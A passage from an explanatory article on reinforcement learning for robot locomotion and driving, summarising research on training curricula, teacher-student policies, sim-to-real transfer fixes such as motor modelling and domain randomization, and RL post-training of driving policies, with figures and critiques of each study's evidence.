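The terrain follows a *curriculum*, a set of tasks ordered from easy to hard. Without one, an untrained policy on steep stairs falls almost immediately whatever it does, so the algorithm learns little. Rudin and colleagues used flat ground, slopes, rough ground, scattered obstacles and stairs. Steps and obstacles grew from 5 to 20 cm, and slopes steepened from 0 to 25 degrees. A robot moved up a level if it walked off the edge of its square, and down if it covered less than half the distance its command required. Robots that completed the hardest level restarted at a random one, so that the policy would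 not lose its ability to cross easier ground. After 500 policy updates, the policy could cross slopes and walk down stairs, and by 1,000 the robots had reached the top level on every type of terrain.

To prepare the policy for real hardware, the team also varied the friction, added noise to the measurements and pushed each robot every 10 seconds. In simulation, the policy succeeded almost every time on stairs with 20 cm steps. The real ANYmal also climbed stairs, but it was less robust because its map of the ground contained errors. These errors caused the most trouble at high speed, so the team limited the commanded speed to 0.6 metres per second.

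### Why a teacher and a student?

A robot's sensors can't measure friction, and a camera may show the top of the snow when the feet will sink well below it. The robot can often work out these ground conditions from its recent movements, because a slipping foot moves differently from one that grips. A policy therefore needs some memory, and training such a policy by RL alone can be very difficult.

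Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues ran into this problem in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020). Their ANYmal robot was "blind", with no cameras or lidar, and relied on its joint sensors and a motion sensor in its body. When they trained a network with a short memory directly by RL, it failed to learn to balance and walk, so they split the training into two stages.

In the first stage, RL trained a teacher that could read hidden information from the simulator: the height and slope of the ground around each foot, the friction, the contact forces and any outside push. The teacher needed no memory, because it received the answers directly. In the second stage, a student learned to copy the teacher using only what the real robot could measure. Its input included the last 100 sets of readings, covering two seconds. Training made this sum as small as possible:

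(teacher's action − student's action)² + (teacher's code − student's code)²

The code is a list of 64 numbers that the teacher's network produces to summarise the ground and contact information. Training the student to reproduce both the code and the action, rather than the action alone, improved its success on steps.

The second stage used the DAgger method. The student controlled the robot, and the teacher, instead of a human expert, labeled the situations the robot encountered with the actions to take. Because the teacher is a program, it can label millions of situations.

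Lee and colleagues tested whether the student inferred hidden conditions by training another network to estimate them from the student's internal signals. On a wet whiteboard, the estimated friction dropped when the first foot slipped. It rose again about two seconds after the robot returned to normal ground, which matches the length of the student's memory. Memory also helped with steps. Students that received only the latest readings failed most often when the hind legs reached the step, probably because they had no record of the front legs hitting it.

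The simulated terrain was rigid and consisted only of hills, steps and stairs, but the real robot walked through mud, snow, rubble and running water. It also carried a 10 kg load, 22.7% of its own weight, over steps of up to 13.4 cm, although no robot had carried a load in simulation. In the Subterranean Challenge, a competition for exploration robots run by the US defence research agency DARPA, two ANYmals completed four one-hour missions, and the walking controller never failed.

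These results show that a simulator doesn't have to reproduce every kind of ground. But a blind robot must touch an obstacle before it can react, so it walks cautiously, and Lee and colleagues warned that it would walk off a cliff if told to.

### Adding vision without trusting it too much

*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes the next ANYmal policy, which used a map of the ground that the robot built from lidar or depth cameras. The policy received 52 ground heights from around each foot, up to 48 cm away. Such maps are often wrong outdoors. Tall grass looks solid, an overhanging branch can look like a wall, and a shiny metal floor can appear to contain a trench.

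The teacher again received perfect information, but Miki and colleagues deliberately corrupted the heights given to the student. In 60% of cases they added ordinary noise, in 30% they shifted the map by large amounts, and in 10% they made it almost useless. The student still had to match the teacher's actions, so it had to learn when to rely on the map and when to rely on what it sensed through its legs. A gate in its network controlled how much of the map information passed through.

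The team tested this by covering the sensors and sending the robot up and down two stairs. It bumped into the first stair, then lifted its legs higher and climbed. On the way down it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance. A block of soft foam looked solid, so the policy's initial estimate of the ground height was too high, but the estimate fell as soon as a foot sank in.

Vision clearly helped on single steps, which were tested ten times at each height. The blind controller's success rate fell at 20 cm, while the new one reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm. On flat ground, the new controller walked at 1.2 metres per second, compared with 0.6 for the blind one, and turned five times as fast. Vision may explain only part of this difference in speed, because Lee and colleagues gave the blind controller no extra reward for walking faster than 0.6 metres per second or turning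 faster than 0.6 radians per second, exactly the speeds it reached.

The best-known test was a 2.2 km hike on the Etzel, a mountain in Switzerland. ANYmal finished without falling in 78 minutes, close to the 76 minutes given in a hiking guide. It stopped only to have its batteries replaced and a detached shoe put back on. *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* (2022) points out that the team didn't test the blind controller in the same outdoor settings. The hike is therefore good evidence that the complete system is robust, but it can't show how much vision contributed.

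Miki and colleagues also report that the robot may step off an edge and fall, because its sensors can't detect the ground hidden behind the edge and the policy treats the surface as continuing. They suggest that a future robot could feel for the ground with a foot where the terrain is uncertain. This is hard to learn with the teacher-student method, since the teacher has perfect information and never needs to check.

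*SleepWalking* (2026) also warns that a student can reach situations the teacher's own runs don't cover. Lee's and Miki's teams reduced that risk by letting the student control the robot during training. Other researchers have combined the two stages. In DreamWaQ, a later method for blind walking, only the critic receives the hidden information. The critic isn't needed after training, so the policy can run on the real robot without that information.

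Robots whose policies use vision have since become much more agile. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) describes a single policy that lets a four-legged robot cross stairs, hurdles, stepping stones and gaps using only its own sensors and computer. The robot briefly reached 6 metres per second while dropping down from an obstacle.

### From days to minutes

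Lee and colleagues needed about 12 hours to train their teacher and four more to train the student. According to Rudin and colleagues, Miki's policy took 120 hours. Rudin and colleagues trained theirs in less than 20 minutes, mainly because they ran the simulation and the learning on the same graphics processor, which avoided copying data back and forth. The comparison somewhat overstates the faster method's advantage, because it had no student stage and Rudin and colleagues say they weren't trying to produce the most robust policy.

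Adding robots doesn't speed up training indefinitely. If the total number of samples per update stays the same, using more robots means taking fewer consecutive steps from each. Below about 25 steps, or half a second of movement, the algorithm had difficulty connecting actions with their consequences. With too few robots, many samples came from nearly identical moments. Rudin and colleagues found the best compromise at 2,048 to 4,096 robots.

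Humanoids have more joints and fall more easily, which pushed training times back up to several hours. In December 2025, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues reduced them again in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* by replacing PPO with two algorithms, FastSAC and FastTD3. Unlike PPO, these algorithms store old trials and reuse them. Their critic estimates the return from a particular action in a particular situation, so it can learn from actions an older version of the policy took. Reuse helps most when the simulator is slow, as it is when it simulates rough ground.

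Algorithms of this type had often been unstable with thousands of robots. Seo and colleagues stabilised them with several adjustments, such as averaging the estimates of two critics and limiting each action based on the joint's range of movement. They also used fewer than ten reward terms, while humanoid projects often use more than 20.

Simulated Unitree G1 and Booster T1 humanoids learned to follow speed commands in 15 minutes of training on one RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for gaming PCs. The training included rough ground, delayed actions, varied body masses and regular pushes. Training with PPO took longer and worked poorly when the pushes came every one to three seconds.

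The 15-minute figure is well supported for walking in simulation, but much less so for walking on hardware. Seo and colleagues marked the stages of training from which they took policies for the real G1 and T1, but the hardware results they describe come from a G1 copying human movements. It danced for more than two minutes, lifted a box and performed a pushing motion. They trained the policies for these movements on four larger data-centre processors, and they give no success rates.

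### Learning from recorded motion

A speed command is enough to train walking, but a reward that describes a cartwheel is hard to write. Researchers can instead give the policy a recording of the movement and reward it for staying close to the recorded motion. This differs from imitation learning as defined earlier because a film of a person contains no motor commands to copy, so RL has to find the commands that make the robot's body follow the motion.

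In *ZEST*, Sleiman, Li and colleagues (2026) applied one such method to Boston Dynamics' Atlas and Spot and to the much smaller G1. The motions came from motion-capture equipment, phone videos and computer animation. Software fitted the human movements to each robot's proportions. The team could film a movement in the morning, train during the day and run it on a robot that evening.

At each step, the policy receives the robot's current readings, its own previous action and the next pose in the recording. It outputs a correction to the recorded joint angles, and a PD controller follows the result. Seven reward terms compare the robot with the recording, including its position, speed, joint angles and the placement of its limbs. Each has the form

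exp(−error² / 4s²)

where s sets how much error is acceptable. For the body's position, s is 0.4 metres, so a robot 40 cm from its reference still earns 78% of the points. This tolerance is useful because videos contain errors, such as feet that slide along the floor, and animators can draw movements that no robot could perform. Further terms reward the robot for each step it completes and penalise jerky actions and exceeding joint or torque limits.

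Training attempts start at random moments in the recording, more often in the parts where the policy fails. For moves such as cartwheels, the simulator also supports the robot's body with an artificial force, which shrinks to zero as the policy improves. Sleiman and colleagues trained a separate policy for each skill they tested on the robots, which took about 10 hours on one graphics processor. All the policies ran on the robots without further training.

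Atlas, which weighs about 100 kg, walked, jogged, crawled on its stomach, turned a cartwheel and performed part of a breakdance. The G1 copied a ballet sequence from video and climbed on and off a box 75 cm high. Spot did a handstand and repeated backflips. The average joint error ranged from about 2 degrees for Atlas's jog to 11 degrees for Spot's backflips.

Those averages include only successful attempts, so they don't show how often the robots failed. In the clearest test of reliability, the G1 climbed up and down the box five times in a row, and it succeeded from every starting position within the range used in training (10 cm forwards or backwards and about 17 degrees of rotation). Outside that range, some attempts failed. The robot couldn't see the box, so it couldn't correct a bad starting position. In another comparison, policies trained in a simulator that ignored the mechanical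 linkages in the G1's waist and ankles did well in simulation but failed at all three movements tested on the real robot.

The method also assumes a flat floor that isn't slippery. Memory helped the blind ANYmal but made training worse here, perhaps because there is less to infer on a known floor with a recording to follow. Sleiman and colleagues say the result could also depend on their network and settings. They have trained one policy to perform many skills, but only in simulation, and they haven't tested it on movements it didn't train on.

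### What MPC still does better

Sleiman and colleagues also compared a multi-skill RL policy with Boston Dynamics' MPC controller on six Atlas movements in simulation. The table gives the average joint error, converted to degrees.

| Movement | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 2.7° | 3.2° |
| Jog | 6.7° | 4.4° |
| Cartwheel | 13.6° | 5.0° |
| Handstand with a twist | Failed | 8.4° |
| Roll on all fours | Failed | 4.9° |
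| Dance from video | Failed | 5.5° |

MPC was slightly more accurate at walking, where the timing of each footstep was clear and the robot stayed well within its limits. It did worse when contacts were hard to predict. This controller must be given the timing of each hand and foot contact in advance, and it can't plan for contact with the knees or torso, so the team left several crawling and rolling movements out of the comparison.

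The test favours RL in some respects. The policy had trained on the same movements, while the MPC controller depended on contact times that the researchers extracted with a simple rule and corrected by hand. Errors in those times contributed to the MPC controller's failure at the dance and its poor result at jogging. A well-tuned MPC controller can also follow a new, physically realistic movement without hours of training, and engineers can inspect the motion it plans.

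Outdoor tests give RL stronger support. Lee and colleagues compared their blind policy with an earlier model-based controller for ANYmal. The policy averaged 0.45 metres per second on moss and 0.34 in mud, while the older controller averaged about 0.20 on both and failed in thick vegetation. These figures understate the difference because they leave out the older controller's falls. However, the comparison covered only one older controller on one robot, so it doesn't establish how a current MPC system would perform.

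Engineers still combine model-based control with RL because the two have different weaknesses. Spot's commercial software uses model predictive control (MPC) to carry out what a learned policy chooses. Methods such as DTC and Opt-Mimic reverse the roles. An optimizer with a physical model plans the motion, and an RL policy learns to follow it. The planner supplies precise movements, while the policy copes with unexpected slips and bumps.

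## What breaks when a walking policy moves onto a real robot, and what repairs it?

Simulators only roughly reproduce the motors, gears and feet that carry out a walking policy's commands. Some of the differences barely affect the robot, while others make it fall on its first step. Engineers usually correct the simulator where they can and train the policy to tolerate the remaining errors.

### Where the simulator is wrong

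The simplest simulated motor instantly delivers any torque the controller requests. A real electric motor has less torque available the faster it turns, because its rotation generates a voltage that opposes the battery's. For a basic motor, the limit is roughly

maximum torque = k(V − kω) / R

where V is the supply voltage, ω the motor's speed, R its electrical resistance and k a constant that depends on its design. If V drops by 10%, so does the motor's top speed. The voltage falls as the battery drains, and it also dips whenever the motors together draw a large current. A running robot can therefore lose power just when it needs the most.

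*High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* describes the effects of such limits on Spot. With early policies, the motors produced less torque than expected, the legs swung forward too slowly, and the joints overshot their targets. The researchers later estimated that friction was more than 20 times higher in the knees than in the hips, because a screw mechanism drives each knee. They also estimated that a knee's maximum torque starts to fall at about 9.5 radians per second and reaches zero at about 25.

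Delay is a second problem, because a late command is based on a position the robot has already left. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) estimated a delay of less than 4 milliseconds on Unitree's four-legged Laikago robot. Their simulated robots stayed upright with delays of up to about 17 milliseconds, so Laikago's delay was well within that limit. They note that the Minitaur robot had enough delay to need special training.

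Sensor errors can be constant as well as random. The Laikago robot estimates its speed partly from an accelerometer, and a constant error in that estimate made the robot drift across the floor when it should have stepped in place. Xie and colleagues corrected the drift by adding an offset while the robot walked.

The feet and the ground can also make a policy walk worse on a real robot. In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) put human shoes on a Unitree Go2, which changed the shape, weight and grip of its feet. When commanded to walk backwards at 0.30 metres per second, the robot reached only 0.10 with shoes and 0.15 without them, so it fell short by half even before it was modified.

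Flexible parts are harder to describe with equations. ANYmal has a spring in each joint, and Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues found in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019) that the joint's response time depended on the size of the movement. Humanoids often have mechanical linkages in their ankles, which many simulated models leave out.

Robots also change with use, and heavy use can break them. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) recorded jumps and kicks on the Unitree G1 humanoid. The movements overheated its joint motors, and two robots broke. Units in a fleet also differ from one another. Menlo, which makes the Asimov humanoid, announced in August 2026 that its policies ran on several units without tuning for each one.

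### Measuring the robot

System identification corrects the simulator with measurements from the real machine. Kosanovic, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2025), in *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simple case on the OP3, a miniature humanoid. They first adjusted the simulated motors' response by hand to match the real ones. The policy transferred but was slightly unstable when the joints moved fast. So they built a test bench where a motor swung a pendulum with different weights, and used the recordings to calculate the motor's friction, internal inertia and torque limit.

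Fitting a simulator to a whole robot is harder. The robot's onboard sensors don't measure the exact height of its body, so engineers can't start the simulation in the same state as the real robot. Small differences at the start grow, and the simulated and real motions soon diverge even if the simulator is nearly right.

The researchers working on Spot avoided this problem by comparing whole collections of readings instead of matching them moment by moment. They ran four sequences of commands five times each on the real robot, recording joint positions, joint speeds and the policy's actions. Then they ran the same commands in simulation and measured how far the simulated readings were from the real ones. One of their two measures was the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that readings must move to turn one distribution into the other. For a single quantity and two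 equally long lists of readings, it can be calculated by sorting both lists and averaging the gaps between matching entries.

A search algorithm then looked for the simulator settings that gave the smallest distance. It tried ten candidates in each of 100 rounds, varying eight numbers for joint friction and the limits on torque and speed. After the researchers retrained the policy with the best settings, Spot's top speed rose from 3.8 to 5.2 metres per second. They also made small changes to the reward weights, so the better simulator may not account for all the gain.

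Modelling Spot's joints, rather than its battery, made the robot faster, but even the improved policy swung its legs too slowly. The researchers blamed limits on power distribution that their model left out. The RAI Institute went further with its Ultra Mobility Vehicle, a wheeled robot with a bicycle frame that can jump and flip. Its engineers modelled the power system from motor torque to battery voltage. They also measured how the wheels bounced when dropped, and randomized the robot's mass, motor strength and ground friction. The institute reports a significantly smaller sim-to-real gap but gives no figures. Since the team made several changes, it isn't clear how much the power model contributed.

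System identification can correct only the properties that engineers include in the model. A good fit to the recorded movements doesn't prove that every value is right, because two errors can cancel out in those movements but not in others.

### A neural network in place of motor equations

Hwangbo and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the torque at each of ANYmal's joints, so they didn't have to write equations for its motors. An earlier model of this type of motor had nearly 100 parameters, many of them hard to measure.

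The data came from running a simple controller that moved the feet up and down by 5 to 10 cm, between 1 and 25 times a second, while people disturbed the robot by hand. All 12 joints have identical motors, so less than four minutes of movement gave more than a million samples. The network received the joint's speed and its distance from the target angle at the current moment, 0.01 seconds earlier and 0.02 seconds earlier. This short history let it account for delays and for the state of the spring, which the sensors don't measure.

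The researchers then placed the network between the policy and the simulated body. The policy chose a target angle, the network predicted the resulting torque, and the simulator used ordinary physics equations to calculate the movement. The combined simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time, and no training session took more than 11 hours on a personal computer.

On recordings set aside for testing, the network's average error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for a motor model that assumed instant, perfect torque. On movements from a trained walking policy, the errors grew to 0.97 and 5.74.

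Hwangbo and colleagues tested three policies on the real ANYmal robot that differed only in the motor model used in training. With the policy trained on a perfect motor, the robot shook its legs violently and fell before completing a step. The same happened with the policy trained on a detailed hand-built model that the researchers had spent more than a week tuning. With the policy trained on the learned model, the robot walked for five minutes under joystick control without falling. A difference this large is convincing even from a few trials, at least for a robot with springy joints like ANYmal's.

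In another test, a 30-second run with a new random command every two seconds, the average speed error was 0.14 metres per second, compared with 0.23 for the best earlier controller. A separate policy for fast running reached 1.5 metres per second, close to the 1.58 it reached in simulation and above ANYmal's previous record of 1.2. Another policy got the robot back on its feet from all nine positions tested, after the team had relaxed a limit on joint speed. But nine trials are too few to establish a high success rate, because a policy that worked only 72% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all nine.

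The policies kept working unchanged through more than three months of heavy use. During that time, engineers added equipment and replaced one drive with a version whose spring was three times as stiff. This is some of the best evidence that a policy can tolerate wear, though the researchers give no fall rate.

The method requires torque sensors in the joints, which many robots lack. It also assumes that each motor works independently. That may not hold for hydraulic robots, where several joints can share a pressure supply.

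### How much should the simulator vary?

Besides modelling the motors, Hwangbo and colleagues trained on 30 versions of ANYmal, with masses up to 15% higher or lower and centres of mass shifted by up to 2 cm. They did this because design drawings leave out cables and electronics, so they expected errors of up to 20% in the mass and balance of the robot's parts.

This is domain randomization. If p stands for the simulator's settings, training no longer maximizes the return J in one world but its average over many:

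average over p of J(policy, p)

The real robot doesn't have to match any one simulated version exactly, as long as it behaves like something within the range used in training. But one policy has to work across that whole range, so a wide range can make the robot's walking overly cautious. For example, if the policy can't detect whether the floor is slippery, it has to walk in a way that is safe on both kinds of floor, which usually means more slowly.

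Researchers disagree about when randomization is necessary. An earlier team had found that policies for the Laikago robot failed on the real machine without further adaptation. Xie and colleagues used the same type of robot without randomizing its physical properties, and got it to walk, trot and pace (a gait in which both legs on one side swing together). They traced the different outcome to two design choices.

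The first was that their policy received an estimate of the body's speed. Without it, the pacing robot often fell sideways. The second was a low stiffness setting in the joint controller, the constant K₁ in the previous section's torque formula. At low stiffness, a joint lags well behind its target, so the target mainly determines how much force the joint applies, and a foot that lands earlier or later than planned causes little trouble. When Xie and colleagues made the joints four times as stiff, the robot sometimes kicked a leg backwards before the foot had reached the ground. Randomization didn't fix the policies that lacked the speed estimate or the ones with stiff joints.

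Xie and colleagues also found that randomizing mass, inertia, stiffness and delay together lowered the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second, both in simulation and on the robot. Randomizing only the delay was more useful, increasing the longest delay the robot could tolerate from 17 to 32 milliseconds, again in both. They conclude that randomization is "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings, and that engineers should vary only the properties that matter.

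Their evidence comes from slow gaits on one type of robot, and they tested only one policy per gait for robustness on hardware because they feared damage. They expect a larger gap for running and jumping, and they accept that ANYmal needed a better motor model. Still, the record-breaking Spot policy is consistent with their advice. The Spot researchers fitted the joint friction and torque limits, since engineers can measure a motor in the laboratory, and then didn't randomize them. They did vary the body's mass, the pushes the robot received and the ground friction, which engineers can't measure for every floor the robot will walk on.

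### Adapting within half a second

A policy doesn't need to be conservative if it can estimate the conditions it is operating in. In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained such a policy in two stages for the Unitree A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot. Their method resembles the teacher-student training described in the previous section, except that the second stage doesn't train a new walking policy.

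In the first stage, the simulator supplies 17 hidden values, including friction, load and motor strength. A small network compresses them into eight numbers, which the walking policy learns to use when choosing its actions. In the second stage, an adaptation module learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of joint movements and commands, much as the blind ANYmal inferred friction from its recent readings. The estimates don't have to be physically correct, as long as they lead to suitable actions.

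On the robot, the module updates its estimate 10 times a second while the policy runs 100 times a second. Kumar and colleagues also tried giving the half-second history directly to a single policy. It walked unnaturally in simulation, and the A1's small computer could run it only 10 times a second.

Training varied the load from nothing to 6 kg, half the robot's weight, and the friction coefficient from 0.05, about as slippery as ice, to 4.5. The real A1 then walked through sand, mud, tall grass and a pile of dirt without failing in any trial, though training had included no sinking ground or vegetation. It succeeded in 70% of trials walking down steps on a hiking trail and 80% on piles of cement and pebbles. These percentages are round, so each probably comes from only about ten trials. The robot was also slow, because going faster than 0.35 metres per second earned no extra reward.

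Some engineers think that giving a policy a history of past readings often masks poor measurement of the robot. Morgenstein, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin who works with Spot, argued in a talk to a robotics company that if the robot has been measured accurately, the policy needs only the current readings and its previous action. He called Spot by far the easiest robot he had trained, because its joint sensors measure output torque and its motors deliver what the policy commands. This seems right for properties of the robot itself. But measuring the motors precisely won't show whether the next patch of ground is soft, and Kumar's approach has a clear advantage there.

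### Using real recordings to correct the simulator

A robot can adapt this way only to conditions that resemble its training. Gao and colleagues instead used recordings of the real robot's mistakes to correct the simulator. Their method, ASAP, has four steps.

1. A policy trained in simulation performs movements on a real G1 while cameras record its position.
2. The simulator replays the same commands. Because its physics is slightly wrong, the simulated robot moves differently.
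3. RL trains a second network to adjust the commands so that the simulated robot follows the recording. The reward also favours small adjustments.
4. The original policy trains further in the corrected simulator. The engineers then run it on the real robot without the correction network.

Suppose the simulated motors are too strong, so the simulated robot can jump but the real one can't. The correction network learns to weaken the leg commands until the simulated jump fails too, and the policy then has to learn a movement that works with weaker legs.

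Gao and colleagues would have needed more than 400 recorded clips to correct all 23 joints. After two robots broke, they settled for correcting only the four ankle joints, using 100 clips. This reduced the average position error of a kick from 61 to 50 mm. For a basketball player's victory pose that wasn't among the recordings, the error fell from 159 to 112 mm. The hardware comparison covered only these two movements, and the results don't show how much the errors varied between runs.

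Gao and colleagues compared ASAP with system identification only in simulation, using a second simulator in place of the real world. After one second of replayed movement, the average position error was 81 mm without correction, 78 mm with system identification and 38 mm with ASAP. But this system identification adjusted only the mass and balance of the robot's body and the settings of its joint controllers. It left out motor friction and the limits on torque and speed, which made a large difference on Spot. The comparison therefore doesn't show that ASAP would beat thorough system identification.

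### Adding random torques to the joints

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, used an approach that needs no recordings. They point out that every error in the simulator's physics has the same effect as some extra torque at the joints. A leg that is heavier than its model, for example, moves like the modelled leg with extra torque resisting its acceleration. Domain randomization produces only the extra torques that the simulator's equations allow. It can change a foot's friction, but it can't produce the effects of soft ground if the simulator has no setting for it.

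At the start of each training attempt, Cha and colleagues create a small neural network with random weights and never train it. The network takes in the robot's state and adds a torque of up to 50 newton-metres at each joint and a force of up to 80 newtons on the body. The same state produces the same disturbance throughout an attempt, but a different one in the next. Half of the simulated robots receive no disturbance, so that the policy also learns a normal gait.

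They tested the method on TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 metres tall and weighing about 100 kg. Its 100:1 gears make the torque that reaches each joint especially uncertain. They compared their method with domain randomization and with an older method that adds random forces unrelated to the robot's state. They repeated the training with different random starting points, which matters because two runs of the same method can produce policies of very different quality.

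On the laboratory floor, policies trained with all three methods worked and followed commands about equally well. The researchers then had the robot walk across a 6 cm thick gym mat at 0.4 metres per second. Every policy trained with domain randomization fell. Some of the policies trained with the older random forces crossed, while others fell or veered badly off course. All the policies trained with the new method crossed.

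This is the most direct hardware comparison of several repairs on one robot, but the mat was only 2 metres long, and the randomized policies may have performed below their potential. In one simulated test with a commanded speed of 0.8 metres per second, the randomized policies averaged only 0.42 metres per second before the researchers made the conditions harder. When the researchers added springs to the simulated joints, those policies stopped moving forward, while the new method's policies averaged 0.36 metres per second.

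### Training for ten more minutes on the robot

If the robot changes after training, engineers can also continue training on the hardware. Tsuruhara and colleagues did this with the Go2 in shoes. They kept the original policy fixed and added connections with about 5,600 adjustable parameters, compared with 190,000 in the policy. These connections had no effect at first, so the robot started with a gait that already worked. PPO then adjusted only the added connections.

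Training took 30,000 steps, or ten minutes at 50 steps a second. The software kept the robot from wandering off by repeatedly choosing destinations inside a 3 by 2 metre area and setting the walking commands accordingly. Nobody had to use the emergency stop.

After the extra training, the robot in shoes walked backwards at 0.25 metres per second, up from 0.10. The original policy reached 0.15 with bare feet, so the extra training seems to have repaired part of the sim-to-real gap as well as the effect of the shoes. However, the researchers measured speed on the real robot for only one command, which they chose because the shoes had caused the biggest loss on it in simulation.

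The broader evidence comes from simulation. Across 24 combinations of speed and direction, shoes reduced the robot's speed to an average of 67% of its barefoot value, and training raised it to 94%. With skates, curved feet and two kinds of Japanese wooden sandal, training cut the average fall rate from 55% to 6%. A person would have to pick up the real robot after each of those early falls. Tsuruhara and colleagues therefore consider the method impractical for changes that make the robot fall often, unless it can also learn to stand up by itself.

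### What simulation still can't predict

These experiments cover unusual ground and extra weight much better than damage or contact with people. Kumar and colleagues varied motor strength by 10% in either direction, which could represent a worn motor but not one that has stopped working. Tsuruhara and colleagues changed the feet, but all four legs still worked. Training often includes random pushes, usually as sudden changes in the body's speed, but a person who leans on the robot or grabs its leg applies force for longer and may respond to what the robot does.

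There is also no established way to calculate how often a real robot will fall from how often it falls in simulation. Xie and colleagues' measurements show why this is difficult. The team increased the load, delay or slope until Laikago could no longer stay balanced for more than ten seconds. The simulated figures average three separately trained policies for each gait, while the real figures come from a single policy.

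| Limit | Trot, simulated | Trot, real | Pace, simulated | Pace, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra load | 9 kg | 10 kg | 20 kg | 8 kg |
| Delay | 17 ms | 16 ms | 17 ms | 16 ms |
| Uphill slope | 11° | 4° | 13° | 4° |
| Downhill slope | 6° | 6° | 11° | 6° |

The simulator was almost exactly right about delay and close on the load a trotting robot could carry, but it overestimated the pacing robot's load limit by a factor of two and a half. One could not have told from the simulated results alone which figures to trust. The pacing policy looked stronger in simulation but carried less than the trotting policy on the real robot.

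Tests built around a suspected weakness may be more informative. Before the gym mat experiment, ordinary walking on the laboratory floor barely distinguished TOCABI's three groups of policies. But in a simulation with soft, uneven ground and altered feet, all three randomized policies fell within six seconds, two of the three trained with the older random forces fell later, and none of the new method's policies fell. The real mat produced the same ranking. That simulation was useful because the researchers had already thought of soft ground. The distance measure for Spot has a similar limitation. It measures how closely the simulator matches the robot on the movements and surfaces that engineers recorded, and a close match doesn't rule out a fall under other conditions.

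## How is reinforcement learning used to train a driving policy?

Developers use RL for driving in three main ways, all of which rely on simulators. They use it to further train a policy that already copies human drivers, to train a policy in digital reconstructions of real streets, or to train one from scratch in traffic made up of copies of itself. An early experiment on a real car shows how quickly RL can learn a simple driving task, and why training on the road is hard to extend.

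### Learning on a real car

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes how the British company Wayve taught a car to follow a lane on 250 metres of private road. The car was a Renault Twizy, a small electric two-seater, with one forward-facing camera. The policy chose a steering angle and a target speed. An attempt ended if the car went faster than 10 km/h, or if a safety driver took over because the car had left its lane and couldn't recover. The reward was the car's forward speed, so the return depended on how far the car got before the attempt ended.

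A policy that worked directly from camera images trained for 37 minutes over 35 attempts, and then needed one intervention on the test drive. Another version, which first compressed each image into a short list of numbers, trained for 15 minutes over 11 attempts and then drove the whole road without intervention. It had covered only 195.5 metres in training, less than the length of the road. A car that only drove straight ahead needed 11 interventions. These are the best results for each version, and the team had already used a simulator to find good settings for the learning algorithm.

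The method becomes less informative as the policy improves, because interventions are the main sign of a mistake and they become rarer. If a policy needs help once every 10,000 km, a car has to drive that far to record one failure. Kendall and colleagues expected this problem. They also pointed out that the reward doesn't include a destination, so a car could learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain.

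Other traffic would have made training harder. When another driver wanted to use the private road, the team could stop and delete that attempt from the training. That wouldn't work on a public road, because much of what a policy has to learn there is how to deal with other drivers.

### Adding a reward to imitation

Recordings of human driving are plentiful, but they contain few dangerous situations. A policy that only copies them gets little guidance on what to do in an emergency. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a project by Waymo, Google and the University of California, Berkeley, used RL to fill that gap. They trained a policy to maximize

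J + λ × average of log P

J is the expected return, as before. P is the probability that the policy gives to the action the human driver took in a recorded situation, and λ sets how much imitation counts. If the policy chooses from a fixed list of actions, log P is 0 when the policy is certain to take the human's action, about −0.7 when the probability is 50% and −4.6 when it is 1%. Both parts of the formula guide the policy in situations that the recordings cover, but elsewhere it has to rely mostly on the reward.

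The reward could therefore be simple, with nothing about traffic rules, comfort or reaching a destination, because the policy was supposed to learn these from human drivers. One term penalised the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle, with the penalty rising to one point at contact. The other penalised it for nearing or leaving the edge of the road, starting a metre inside the edge and reaching a maximum of two points a metre beyond it. Training alternated between RL and imitation throughout, with eight RL updates for every imitation update.

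The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. To find difficult segments, the team trained a separate network to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would crash or nearly crash in each one. The table shows how often policies trained on the most difficult 10% hit something or left the road in simulation. Route progress is the distance a policy covered relative to the human driver.

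| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all segments | Route progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop imitation | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and RL | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest 1% of segments, the combined method failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation, the best method without a reward. Across all segments, it failed slightly more often, though the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. It also covered less of the route. The experiment supports adding RL for dangerous situations, but it doesn't show that RL makes ordinary driving safer. In a further test, a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a major increase in failures.

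Some failures may also have been artifacts of the simulator, because other vehicles replayed recorded movements and couldn't react to the car. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined method and found that in 15 of them, another vehicle had hit the car after it moved away from the recorded human path. The same happened in only 6 of 40 failures with closed-loop imitation. In some of those cases, a human driving the other vehicle might have braked.

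### Post-training for larger driving models

Yang and colleagues use the term *post-training* for any refinement of a driving policy after its initial imitation training. When developers use RL for this step, they typically maximize

average reward − λ × distance from the imitation policy

Like the imitation term above, the second part helps the policy retain human driving behavior while it is trained to earn more reward. The reward can capture qualities that imitation misses. For example, two planned paths may be equally far from the one a human took, but only one may involve needless hard braking.

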